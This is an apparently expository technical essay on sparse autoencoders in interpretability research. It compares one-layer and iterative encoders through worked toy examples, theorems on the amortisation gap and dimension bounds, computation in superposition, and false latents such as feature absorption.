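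Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, and they trained the SAE on the outputs of the MLP's 512 neurons. One matrix reduces those outputs to 128 numbers, which the model adds to its running vector. Another matrix turns that vector into logits, the scores for each possible next token. Apart from a rescaling step, every step from the neurons' outputs to the logits is linear.

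Even the one-layer encoder is too strong by the argument's own standard, because it has a ReLU and the rest of the model does not. In the toy model's pentagon, for example, no single dot product reliably recovers the features, even when only one is active, at strength 1. A ReLU with its threshold at 0.31 recovers them exactly, after rescaling. A map from 512 numbers to 128 must also discard at least 384 dimensions. If a latent's column lies in those dimensions, the latent can lower the reconstruction error without affecting the output.

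But linearity also weakens the worry about iterative methods. If the activation is a sum of features with strengths $f_j$ and directions $d_j$, and $M$ stands for all the later matrices multiplied together, the MLP layer's contribution to the logits is approximately

$$M x = \sum_j f_j\, M d_j .$$

A feature affects the logits in proportion to its strength, even if no component could isolate it, unless its direction falls in the discarded dimensions. If an iterative method correctly finds a feature at strength 0.25 that the SAE leaves at zero, that feature changes the logits a quarter as much as it would at full strength. It would be odd to leave it out of an explanation of the output just because the model cannot isolate it. The serious risk of using a stronger method on this transformer is that it reports features that are not present.

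Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because its later computation is nearly linear, and they acknowledged that this might make their results less likely to apply to deeper models. Researchers have since trained SAEs on activations that later layers process. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the residual stream midway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The comparison with an MLP layer makes more sense there, although critics reply that the model can use the many remaining layers, not just one, to recover a feature.

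### A better version of the argument

The argument is much stronger if it doesn't rely on NP-hardness or the resemblance between SAEs and MLP layers. A feature can play a separate role in the transformer's later computation only if some later component can distinguish it from the other features. If no later component could compute a latent's values, even approximately, then the latent doesn't describe anything the model can use separately. In the framework of usable information, an encoder should not extract more information than the model's later components can.

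In the pentagon, matching pursuit finds a weak feature that a ReLU encoder misses. A neuron in the next layer that must never respond to the feature's neighbours will fail to respond to the weak feature for the same reason that the encoder misses it. Matching pursuit is then right that the feature is present in the activation, but the feature does not affect what this neuron does.

Training may also lead a model to store features in a form that its other components can read easily. In a note on feature manifolds (families of related features whose directions vary continuously), Anthropic researchers suggested in 2024 that models probably benefit from being able to read features linearly and without noise. If so, simple methods should be able to recover most of the features a transformer uses, and when an encoder needs many steps to find a feature, we should doubt that the transformer uses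 it. However, the researchers also pointed out that neighbouring points on a manifold have nearly parallel directions, which makes them hard to separate linearly even though the model may need to tell them apart.

This version limits which latents we should accept, but it still allows strong methods during training. A researcher could use iterative inference to learn a better dictionary and then keep only the latents that a neuron-like reader can reproduce. How strict the rule is depends on which readers we accept.

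A weak encoder does not guarantee that its latents are features of the model either. As one check, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a transformer with randomised weights. Latents from the randomised model had a higher median automated interpretability score than those from the trained model, largely because many latents from the randomised model fired on just one token. Human raters preferred the latents from the trained model. Bricken and colleagues said the abundance of single-token latents fits the hypothesis that dictionary learning finds features of the dataset rather than of the transformer's representations.

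They also found a cluster of latents that almost never fired and were rarely interpretable, which they judged to be artefacts of SAE training. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the latents fell into such a cluster, and nearly all of those shared one reading direction. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, which he took as a sign that it was a real property of the model. So researchers disagreed about which latents were artefacts even with the simplest encoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a recent review, still treats the match between active latents and the model's features as something to evaluate separately.

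### How researchers have received the argument

The one-layer design spread quickly. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes it as the baseline used by Bricken and colleagues and by later studies. In *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher who also trains SAEs noted that Anthropic's architecture seemed almost identical to the one both teams had used eight months earlier. It is hard to tell how much the worry that stronger methods recover too much contributed to the design's spread, since it also took little compute and scaled well.

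Valentin and colleagues address this argument in an article for the Stanford AI Lab. They quote both reasons for choosing an SAE, but stop just before the comparison with MLP layers. They then revive K-SVD, a 20-year-old classical algorithm that updates the dictionary columns one at a time. Their version takes 8 minutes to learn a dictionary for a language model's activations, whereas they estimate that a naive version would need over 30 days.

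This answers much, but not all, of the objection about scale. Their method handles millions of activations, whereas Bricken and colleagues used billions. Valentin and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the square of the number of dictionary columns. Doubling the dictionary would then require at least four times the data, which supports the original emphasis on large datasets.

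They address the worry about strength only indirectly. Their dictionaries perform about as well as SAE dictionaries on a standard benchmark, and they conclude that SAEs already find strong solutions. If so, the classical method is not much stronger in practice, and there is less reason to worry that it recovers too much. But the scores could also be similar because the benchmark doesn't detect the features on which the two methods differ, and similar scores don't show whether the transformer has access to the features either method finds.

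Others have argued that the weak encoder itself causes errors. Costa, Fel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on images of handwritten digits and concluded that shallow encoders implicitly rely on features being nearly perpendicular, which limits how well they extract correlated ones. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) introduces an encoder designed for concepts that no linear boundary can separate, and reports that it finds concepts other SAEs miss. Neither result refutes the better version of the argument, because the parts of the model that read its activations might still be unable to compute a feature that only the stronger encoder finds.

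*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual nearly linear encoder is too limited to learn the standard solutions to the sparse coding problem, which are the only ones for which a practical theory of identifiability exists. A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it, so different training runs should arrive at essentially the same one. A researcher who chooses a weak encoder to avoid false features therefore gives up the best available theoretical reason to think that the dictionary is not just one of many that fit the activations equally well.

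## What one layer can read and what stronger inference can recover

Three features in two dimensions are enough to produce an activation that an iterative method can read correctly and a single layer can't.

### Three features in a plane

Let three features have directions of length one that point 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

Their strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3$ are never negative, and at most two of the features are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to store colours, with red, green and blue as the three features. The limit of two makes the code unique. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged, and a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) gives the same activation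 as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). Only the dark red has at least one strength of zero, so a method that finds a code with at most two active features has found the right one. This is not true of the pentagon, where features 1 and 3 together can give the same activation as feature 2 alone.

Now let feature 1 be active at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1. The activation is

$$x = 3d_1 + d_2 = (2.5,\ 0.866).$$

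Reading feature 2 along its own direction gives $d_2 \cdot x = -1.25 + 0.75 = -0.5$. ReLU turns this into zero, so the encoder misses the feature. Each unit of feature 1 lowers the reading of feature 2 by 0.5, so the encoder misses feature 2 whenever feature 1 is at least twice as strong.

No other weights fix this. Suppose $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ gave the correct strength of feature 2 for every permitted code. While feature 2 is active, the result must not change with the strength of feature 1, so $w \cdot d_1 = 0$. The same goes for feature 3, so $w \cdot d_3 = 0$. But the three directions sum to zero, so $w \cdot d_2 = 0$ too, and the reading doesn't depend on feature 2.

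A one-layer reading can't even reliably detect whether feature 2 is active. Feature 2 is absent when the activation lies in the wedge between $d_1$ and $d_3$, and active everywhere else in the plane. A linear reading with a threshold divides the plane along a straight line, which can't match the edge of the wedge because that edge has a corner. More generally, a boundary that is flat in the space of features can bend when a network compresses the features into fewer dimensions, as Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe.

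Two readings can make a corner. Take $u = (0,\ 1.155)$ and $v = (-1,\ 0.577)$. Then $u \cdot x = f_2 - f_3$ and $v \cdot x = f_2 - f_1$. If feature 2 is active, at least one of the other two is absent, so at least one of these readings is exactly right. A wrong reading is always too low, so the larger one is correct. If feature 2 is absent, neither reading is positive. Therefore

$$f_2 = \max(0,\ u \cdot x,\ v \cdot x)$$

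for every permitted code. For the activation above, the two readings are 1 and −2, and the result is 1.

An MLP encoder can compute this with one hidden layer of three units, because $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ and $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$. The ReLU at its output then sets negative values to zero. One transformer layer cannot recover the feature, but two could do so easily, with one neuron in each MLP layer. The first neuron would compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(v \cdot x - u \cdot x)$ and add the result to the running vector along a spare direction. The second would add this number to $u \cdot x$, apply its own ReLU and recover feature 2 exactly (if we ignore the rescaling step between layers).

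Matching pursuit also finds it. It first picks feature 1 at strength 2.5, which leaves a remainder of $(0,\ 0.866)$, and then picks feature 2 at strength 0.75. These are the right features, but their strengths are slightly low. Further rounds bring them closer to 3 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit reaches 3 and 1 in two steps because it refits all the strengths after each pick.

The readings along the features' own directions are 2.5, −0.5 and −2, so a TopK encoder that keeps two latents would choose the right ones. But it would assign feature 2 a strength of −0.5, or zero if a ReLU follows. A one-layer encoder can therefore identify which features are active but get their strengths wrong.

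The example also depends on the features having unequal strengths. If every feature is either absent or active with a strength of exactly 1, an active feature always gives a reading of 0.5 or 1 along its own direction, and an absent one gives zero or less. Any threshold between 0 and 0.5 then detects all three features without error.

### The amortisation gap theorem

O'Neill and colleagues prove that no one-layer encoder can recover features exactly when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose the activation has $n$ dimensions and there are $m > n$ features, of which up to $k \geq 2$ are active at once. Their theorem assumes that the dictionary has the *restricted isometry property*, meaning that it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. Barin-Pacela and colleagues explain why this makes codes unique. Two codes with $k$ active features each can differ in at most $2k$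 entries. If the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries, it can't map the difference between two distinct codes to zero, so they can't produce the same activation.

The right code is therefore recoverable in principle, and the theorem states that a one-layer encoder must still have an amortisation gap. For non-negative strengths and an encoder without a bias, the proof takes four steps:

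1. The activation is $x = Df$, where $D$ is the dictionary and $f$ is the true code. The encoder's readings before the ReLU are $W_e x = W_e D f$. Write $P = W_e D$ for the $m \times m$ matrix that takes the true code straight to the readings. Its rank is at most $n$, because all the information passes through the $n$ numbers of the activation.
2. Activate feature $i$ alone at strength 1. Reading $i$ must equal 1, so $P_{ii} = 1$.
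3. Activate features $i$ and $j$ together, both at strength 1. Reading $i$ is now $P_{ii} + P_{ij}$. It must still equal 1, so $P_{ij} = 0$.
4. Repeat this for every pair. All entries off the diagonal are zero, so $P$ is the identity matrix and has rank $m$. But its rank is at most $n$, which is smaller than $m$.

In the plane with three features, if each feature's own direction serves as its reading direction, the matrix is

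$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has rank 2. It passes the second step, because ReLU removes the negative entries when only one feature is active. It fails the third, because two features at strength 1 each give a reading of 0.5. So the encoder handles one feature at a time perfectly well, and the trouble begins with pairs.

O'Neill and colleagues leave out the bias to keep the proof simple, but say that the result also holds with one. A bias adds the same constant to reading $i$ in steps 2 and 3, so comparing them still gives $P_{ij} = 0$. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ can't be zero, because then reading $i$ would be the same whether or not feature $i$ was active. The matrix is therefore still diagonal with no zeros on the diagonal, and its rank is still too high. The same steps also rule out exact recovery for JumpReLU and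 TopK encoders, because the proof only uses the readings of active features, which these encoders pass on unchanged when they keep them.

The theorem is quite narrow, though. It requires the encoder to recover every sparse code exactly, so a tiny error on one code is enough for an amortisation gap, and the proof doesn't show how large the gap is or how often it occurs. In an appendix, O'Neill and colleagues compare their theorem with earlier results on shallow autoencoders that seem to contradict it, such as the one by Rangamani and colleagues. Those results assume that the codes come from a suitable random distribution, and show that the encoder finds the active features with high probability. An encoder can do this and still fail on some codes. The theorem also covers only a single pass, and its restriction on rank doesn't apply to LISTA or to encoders with several ReLU layers.

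The proof applies to any linear map followed by a ReLU, including the first half of a transformer's MLP layer. So the next layer of the model can't recover all the features exactly either, however many neurons it has. Someone who worries about strong encoders can therefore accept the theorem and reply that the SAE's encoder is limited in the same way as the model.

### How many dimensions each kind of reading needs

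Garg and colleagues relax the question by allowing each reading to be off by up to $\epsilon$. They calculate how many dimensions are needed for every combination of up to $k$ active features to be readable, and the number depends on the reading method.

If any method is allowed, about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover every code exactly, given a suitable dictionary. L1 minimisation achieves this, by a classical result from compressed sensing. Specifying which $k$ of the $m$ features are active takes roughly the same amount of information.

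For linear readings, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice. If every two directions overlap by at most $\mu$, the other active features can shift a reading by up to $k\mu$, so keeping the error within $\epsilon$ requires $\mu \le \epsilon/k$. Random directions in $n$ dimensions overlap by at most about $\sqrt{(\log m)/n}$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon/k$ gives $n \approx k^2 (\log m)/\epsilon^2$.

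They also prove that no choice of directions can do much better. Linear reading needs at least about

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions. Their proof is a quantitative relative of the rank argument above. The matrix $P$ now only has to be *close* to the identity, with entries near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a matrix of low rank with ones on its diagonal must have some sizeable entries off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues apply it to every large group of features and find that each group contains a pair in which one feature shifts the reading of the other by more than $\epsilon/k$. A theorem about graphs then gives them a single feature whose reading at least $2k$ others shift by that much. At least $k$ of those push it in the same direction. When exactly those $k$ features are active, the reading is off by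 more than $\epsilon$.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million features, of which 100 are active. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear reading needs about 20,000. They conclude that a typical hidden size of 4,096 is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too small for linear reading.

I would not rely too heavily on these numbers. Both formulas leave out a constant factor, and a factor of five in either could move its result to the other side of 4,096. Such factors can be large. For a million features with 100 active and an allowed error of 0.5, the simple construction that proves the upper bound needs about 2.2 million dimensions, more than one per feature. The lower bound for features with graded strengths also has a side condition that this example doesn't meet. Meeting it with an error of 0.5 would take 20 million features, for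 which the formulas give about 1,200 and 26,500 dimensions. The growth with $k$ is more reliable than any of these figures. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and nearly quadruples those needed for linear reading.

### Why a bias and a ReLU barely help

Garg and colleagues show that adding a ReLU to a linear encoder, as SAEs do, does not move it from the second formula to the first. They consider yes-or-no features and require only that each reading exceed some threshold exactly when its feature is active. This is much easier than estimating a feature's strength, but the lower bound stays the same.

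Suppose $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$ is positive exactly when the feature is active. Then $w \cdot x$ is greater than $-b$ exactly when the feature is active, so a threshold on the linear reading detects the feature without the ReLU. The same holds for any activation function that never decreases and acts on each latent separately, including JumpReLU, because such a function never reverses the order of two numbers. It doesn't hold for TopK, which compares latents with one another.

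This seems to conflict with the many toy models in which a ReLU helps a great deal. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses an extreme case in which a network writes two features in a single dimension, one along $+1$ and the other along $-1$, so the activation is $f_1 - f_2$. The best linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A ReLU recovers each feature perfectly unless both are active, and the unexplained share goes to zero as the features become rarer. But the toy model's score is an average, so the rare cases where both features are active hardly affect it, whereas Garg and colleagues require the reading to be right for every combination. The survey notes that recovery bounds that appear to contradict each other often differ in this way, by assuming a different decoder, distribution of feature strengths or permitted error.

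### Typical combinations and the worst case

A language model doesn't encounter every combination of features, so the worst case may be too strict a standard. Two recent papers study the typical case.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes one combination of active features in advance and then draws all the feature directions at random. Each active feature shifts a given reading by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, up or down. In the worst case, all $k$ shifts have the same sign and add up to $k/\sqrt{n}$. With random signs they partly cancel, and the total is closer to $\sqrt{k/n}$. The required number of dimensions therefore grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. Without noise, all $m$ readings are within $\epsilon$ of the truth, except with probability $\delta$, if

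$$n \geq \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

The table compares the three results for a million features with 100 active:

| Reading | Must work for | Dimensions, up to a constant | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation | every combination | $k \log(m/k)$ | 920 |
| Linear | one combination, random directions | $k \log m$ | 1,400 |
| Linear | every combination | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 20,000 |

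In the second row, the one-layer encoder looks almost as good as L1 minimisation, but the row omits a constant that we know for this encoder. For an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's inequality requires about 153 dimensions per active feature, or 15,300 for 100 of them. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it would cover at most 26 active features. In simulations with up to 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, Vompa found that a closely related approximation predicted the failure rates well once failures were rare.

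Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a ReLU encoder whose reading directions equal the dictionary columns. Each feature is either present or absent, and the encoder succeeds if it activates exactly the right latents, at any positive value. If the features are active at random and the dictionary columns are spread out evenly, the encoder almost always succeeds with up to about $n/\log m$ active features. If it must succeed on every combination, the limit for random directions falls to about $\sqrt{n/\log m}$. For $n = 4{,}096$ dimensions and $m$ = one million features, the limits are roughly 300 and 17 active features, again ignoring constants.

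Vompa's theorem does not show that one layer is enough in practice. The theorem fixes a combination of features before choosing their directions. Once the directions are fixed, one layer will still misread some combinations, and a trained model's directions and the combinations it meets are not random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. Each then adds to the reading of the other, which does no harm while they appear together, but in a text about Christmas in July the model has to distinguish them. Vompa calls the connection between the theorem and real language models speculative.

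Weak features are harder to detect, because separating active features from absent ones requires an error below about half the strength of the weakest active feature. Since the required dimensions grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, detecting a feature at a tenth of full strength takes 100 times as many dimensions as detecting one at full strength, if the other active features may be at full strength. L1 minimisation doesn't need these extra dimensions when the activation contains no noise, because it recovers every code exactly whatever the feature strengths. With noise, it also loses features weaker than the noise, but it can account for interference from the known features, so that interference doesn't add to the noise.

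### The features in dispute

In the earlier example of a model with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, these results place the dispute between about 40 and 550 active features, ignoring constants. In this range, the activation determines the features and an iterative method can find them, but no set of one-layer readings works for every combination. Below it, suitable directions would let a set of linear readings handle every combination, so a one-layer encoder and an iterative method should agree. Above it, nonlinear methods are no longer guaranteed to recover the features, and a latent that one of them activates may well be an artefact.

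Real SAEs plausibly fall in this range. The one-layer SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small had 16,896 latents, of which about 36 were active on an average activation. If these latents were the model's features, then by the formulas it would take about 220 dimensions to recover them nonlinearly and 2,200 to read them linearly, and the model's 768 dimensions lie between the two. But the true number of active features could be much higher than the number of active latents in an SAE trained with a sparsity penalty.

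A one-layer encoder may find a feature in the disputed range on most texts but miss it when the feature is weak, when a strong feature points partly away from it, or when an unusual combination of features is active. So the dispute is often more about a latent's value on particular texts than about whether the latent should be in the dictionary. This affects how to test the claim, because a latent that the model clearly uses on some texts may have values on other texts that only a strong encoder produces.

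All of these bounds also assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it. So even with the 920 dimensions in the example, a stronger encoder may not find the model's features in practice.

There is no comparable bound for the transformer's remaining layers, the reader that matters most. They are stronger than one linear reading, but they have a fixed depth and a limited number of neurons, and nobody has shown where they fall between the two formulas. Garg and colleagues leave even two-layer decoders as an open problem. In the plane, one hidden neuron closed the gap completely, but thousands of overlapping features could require far more hidden neurons than a transformer has.

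Vompa argues that transformers can perform stronger inference than a one-layer SAE, citing a proof that they can implement LISTA-type iterative decoding algorithms. He concludes that language models may pack features too densely for such an SAE to read. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them or that a model would use its layers for decoding when it could store the features in a more readable form. Vompa says it is unknown how far language models use this ability.

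### Computing with features in superposition

So far, we have discussed only how a layer reads features. A layer with a few thousand neurons has only a few thousand readings, which Garg and colleagues observe is far too few to extract an exponential number of features one by one. If models really have that many features, their layers must work on them in some other way.

Elhage and colleagues had already shown that a toy model can compute absolute values on features in superposition. They suggested that real networks might be noisily simulating much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into theorems for yes-or-no features.

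The next layer may be unable to compute with a feature even if a threshold on a linear reading can detect it. The threshold may separate texts with the feature from texts without it while the gap between the two groups is tiny compared with the spread within each. In such cases, there may be no MLP layer after which a linear reading can detect "feature 1 and feature 2". If both features are linearly accessible to within a small error, two neurons can read them, and both "1 and 2" and "1 or 2" are then linearly accessible in the layer's output. This supports the case for weak encoders, at least for the very next layer, because a feature that only an iterative method can recover is a poor input for a single layer's logic.

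The main example is a layer that has to compute "A and B" for every pair of features. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only if both features are active. A thousand features would require 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues use far fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it responds when at least two features in its subset are active. They read "A and B" by averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Some of these neurons also respond when A and B are not both active, for example when A and C are active and the subset also contains C. But few of the averaged neurons have C in their subsets, so these false responses have little effect on the average. When the number of active features stays fixed and the total number $m$ grows, this takes at most about $m^{2/3}$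 neurons, up to logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition.

The paper also proves that a wide enough layer with *random* weights makes all these pairs linearly accessible. Training isn't necessary. This complicates the case for weak encoders, because a one-layer reading could then detect "A and B" in a model that never learned the combination and never uses it. Linear accessibility is a sensible requirement for a feature that the next layer uses, but it is cheap enough that a network can meet it for an enormous number of combinations by accident. (An SAE would still spend a latent on such a combination only if that lowered its loss.)

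Errors build up if a network repeats this over many layers. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1, and prove that a network of width $n$ can then imitate circuits of width about $n^{1.5}$, as long as few features are active at each stage. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of tasks, including computing many pairwise ANDs, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. This is because computing $m$ features takes on the order of $m \log m$ parameters, and $n$ neurons have only about $n^2$ connections.

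Adler and Shavit also give a construction that nearly reaches their limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the difference between the two constructions to how they clean up errors. Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after every stage, whereas Hänni and colleagues keep the features approximately linear throughout. For a width of 4,096, the formulas give about 260,000 and 2 million features. Storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing them. Adler and Shavit point out that a number of neurons proportional to $\log m$ can be enough to represent $m$ features. We therefore can't infer much about how many features a model computes from the number of directions that fit into an activation.

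In both constructions, a linear reading with at most a threshold can recover the features at every stage, without iterative decoding. A model could therefore do a great deal of computation in superposition while keeping its features readable by a single layer. If trained transformers work like this, a good one-layer encoder should find most of the features they use. But these networks were designed by hand, for yes-or-no features and very large sizes, and there is no obvious reason training would produce the same solution. In the example in the plane, a transformer could leave feature 2 unreadable at one layer and recover it exactly at the next, using one neuron.

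## The errors that weak and strong encoders make

In the example with three features in a plane, an encoder with a hidden layer uses its extra power to recover a feature that is in the activation. That power can also produce a latent that matches no feature of the model, even though the decoder is linear.

### How a false latent lowers the loss

Suppose a model represents "cat" along $a$ and "happy" along $b$, where this time $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length one. The features' strengths $p$ and $q$ are never negative and vary independently, and the activation is $x = pa + qb$. An SAE with decoder columns $a$ and $b$ can rebuild $x$ exactly with latent values $p$ and $q$, for a total of $p + q$.

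Now add a third column, $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which points halfway between the two. The SAE can put whatever the two features have in common on $c$ and leave the remainder on $a$ or $b$:

$$x = \sqrt{2}\,\min(p,q)\,c + \big(p - \min(p,q)\big)\,a + \big(q - \min(p,q)\big)\,b .$$

For $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, this gives 1.41 on $c$ and 2 on $a$. The reconstruction is still exact, but the values add up to 3.41 instead of 4, so the L1 penalty is lower. In general, the new code lowers this sum by 0.59 times the weaker of the two strengths, so its penalty is never higher than the true code's.

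Someone who read the texts on which $c$ is active would find a happy cat in every one, and might conclude that the model has a feature for happy cats. The "cat" latent also gets worse, because its value is now $p - \min(p,q)$, which is zero whenever "happy" is at least as strong as "cat", however clearly the activation represents a cat.

A one-layer encoder can't produce this code. The value on $c$ has to be $\sqrt{2}\,q$ when "happy" is the weaker feature and $\sqrt{2}\,p$ when "cat" is, and no single linear reading equals both. Adding a ReLU doesn't help, because a linear reading followed by a ReLU is always convex, meaning that its value halfway between two points is never above the average of its values at those points. But $\min(p,q)$ is 0 for the activations $2a$ and $2b$, and 1 for $a + b$, which lies halfway between them, so it isn't convex.

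A ReLU encoder that rebuilds every activation exactly can't make even partial use of $c$. Suppose it puts $\sqrt{2}\,m$ on $c$. Then it must put $p - m$ on $a$ and $q - m$ on $b$. All three outputs are convex, so $m$ and $-m$ are both convex, which makes $m$ linear. When only one feature is active, $m$ must be zero, because otherwise the other feature's latent would have to be negative. Since $m$ is linear and zero along both $a$ and $b$, it is zero everywhere.

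An encoder with a hidden layer can compute this code, because $\min(p,q) = p - \mathrm{ReLU}(p - q)$. If the dictionary contains $c$ and $\lambda$ is small, FISTA also finds this code (with slightly smaller values), since no other exact code has a lower penalty. So the training objective favors the false latent, and the stronger encoder makes it possible to learn.

When $p = 3$ and $q = 1$, matching pursuit instead picks $a$ and then $b$, which is the true code, because the readings are 3 on $a$, 1 on $b$ and 2.83 on $c$. It starts with $c$ only if the weaker strength is more than 0.41 times the stronger one.

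The theorems in favour of stronger inference assume that the dictionary never maps a sparse nonzero code to zero. The column $c$ also violates this assumption, because $a + b - \sqrt{2}\,c = 0$. The activation $3a + b$ can therefore also be written as $2a + \sqrt{2}\,c$. Both codes have two active latents, and a solver is not guaranteed to find the right one.

### What the decoder and the penalty rule out

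The linear decoder limits where false latents can lower the loss. Each of its columns has length one, and a sum of vectors is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so the values in an exact code add up to at least the length of the activation. If "cat" is active alone at strength 3, the activation has length 3 and the true code reaches this minimum, so no additional latent can lower the loss on that text. False latents can therefore reduce the L1 penalty only where several features are active at once.

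This excludes many properties that a powerful encoder could compute. For example, a hidden layer can easily detect "cat or happy, but not both". But a latent for this property would not help, because on each text that has it, a single correct latent already does as well as any code can.

Where several features are active, the penalty leaves room for more than one kind of false latent. These are three exact codes for $3a + b$:

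| Columns used | Active latents | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 4 |
| $a$ and $c$ | 2 | 3.41 |
| one column along $3a + b$ itself | 1 | 3.16 |

An SAE can encode a mixture of features most sparsely with a single latent that stands for that mixture. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, warned that a wider SAE may use its extra columns to represent the same common features in different proportions. If it does, a rare feature may never get a column, because leaving it out adds little reconstruction error.

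*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies optimal solutions to the L1 problem in the limiting case of a strong encoder, one that makes no inference errors. If the dictionary is wide enough, an optimal SAE can memorise its data by using one latent for each data point, or for each group of points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias.

A very wide SAE can memorise its training activations even with a one-layer TopK encoder. If $N$ activations all point in different directions, the SAE can have $N$ latents, each using one activation's direction as both its reading direction and its decoder column. Each activation's reading is largest on its own latent, where it equals the activation's full length, so TopK with $k = 1$ keeps that latent and rebuilds the activation exactly. Till noted in a reply to a commenter that with a ReLU, nearby latents would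 also fire unless all the activations had the same length. Real SAEs have far fewer latents than training activations, so they can't memorise everything, but they can memorise frequent combinations.

TopK and the L1 penalty rule out different errors. The first two codes in the table activate the same number of latents, so a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ gains nothing from $c$. However, TopK permits latents that partly cancel. Suppose every activation is a multiple $sv$ of a single direction $v$. Two columns at 60 degrees on either side of $v$, each with the value $s$, add up to $sv$, although neither points along $v$. An L1 penalty would discourage this, because the two values sum to $2s$, while a column along $v$ would need only $s$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs with one-layer encoders rebuild such activations perfectly, and that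 the active columns of two of these SAEs can be almost perpendicular.

### Combinations that a one-layer encoder can reach

The argument that one-layer encoders cannot compute the "happy cat" latent assumes that the two features' strengths vary independently. If each feature is either absent or active at strength 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ equals $\min(p,q)$, so a one-layer encoder can compute it. A commenter on Till's essay wrote out such an encoder, with one latent for each feature alone and one for the two together.

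Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of failure in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used two sets of two features, and one feature from each set was active in every example. The SAEs learned latents for pairs of features instead of the four individual features. Changing the learning rate and the L1 coefficient over two orders of magnitude rarely helped, and a penalty on overlapping columns did not help.

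Commenters objected that the data themselves favoured the combinations, and a short calculation supports them. If a dictionary uses the diagonal directions between the features, an exact code for strengths $p$ and $q$ adds up to $\sqrt{2}\max(p,q)$. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, this averages 0.94, whereas a code using the true features averages 1. But when only one feature is active, the diagonals give a penalty 41 percent higher. If the two features are active independently of each other, the diagonals lower the average penalty only when each feature is active more than 88 percent of the time. The false latent from the "happy cat" example lowers the penalty however rarely the two features coincide, as long as the dictionary has a spare column.

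Anders and colleagues also ran a version in which three quarters of the examples contained a single feature. By the same calculation, the average loss was 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. Some SAEs still learned combinations, so they had not found the best solution. A weak encoder can therefore learn false latents either because they give a lower loss than the true features or because training stops at a poor solution.

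### Feature absorption

Many features in language imply others. For example, every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose $b$ is active only when $a$ is, and never more strongly. Then $\min(p,q)$ is $q$, which a one-layer encoder can read directly. The SAE can put $\sqrt{2}\,q$ on $c$ and $p - q$ on $a$. It then no longer needs a column for $b$, so the code with the smaller total activation doesn't require a wider dictionary.

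In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption, because the specific latent absorbs the general feature. They first produced it with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When feature 1 could fire only with feature 0, one latent learned the sum of the two directions, and the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present.

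Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google, using a task with known answers, naming a word's first letter. One latent in an early layer seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its column pointed about a fifth as much along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's column did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much. Setting the "short" latent to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to spell the word. This effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's column.

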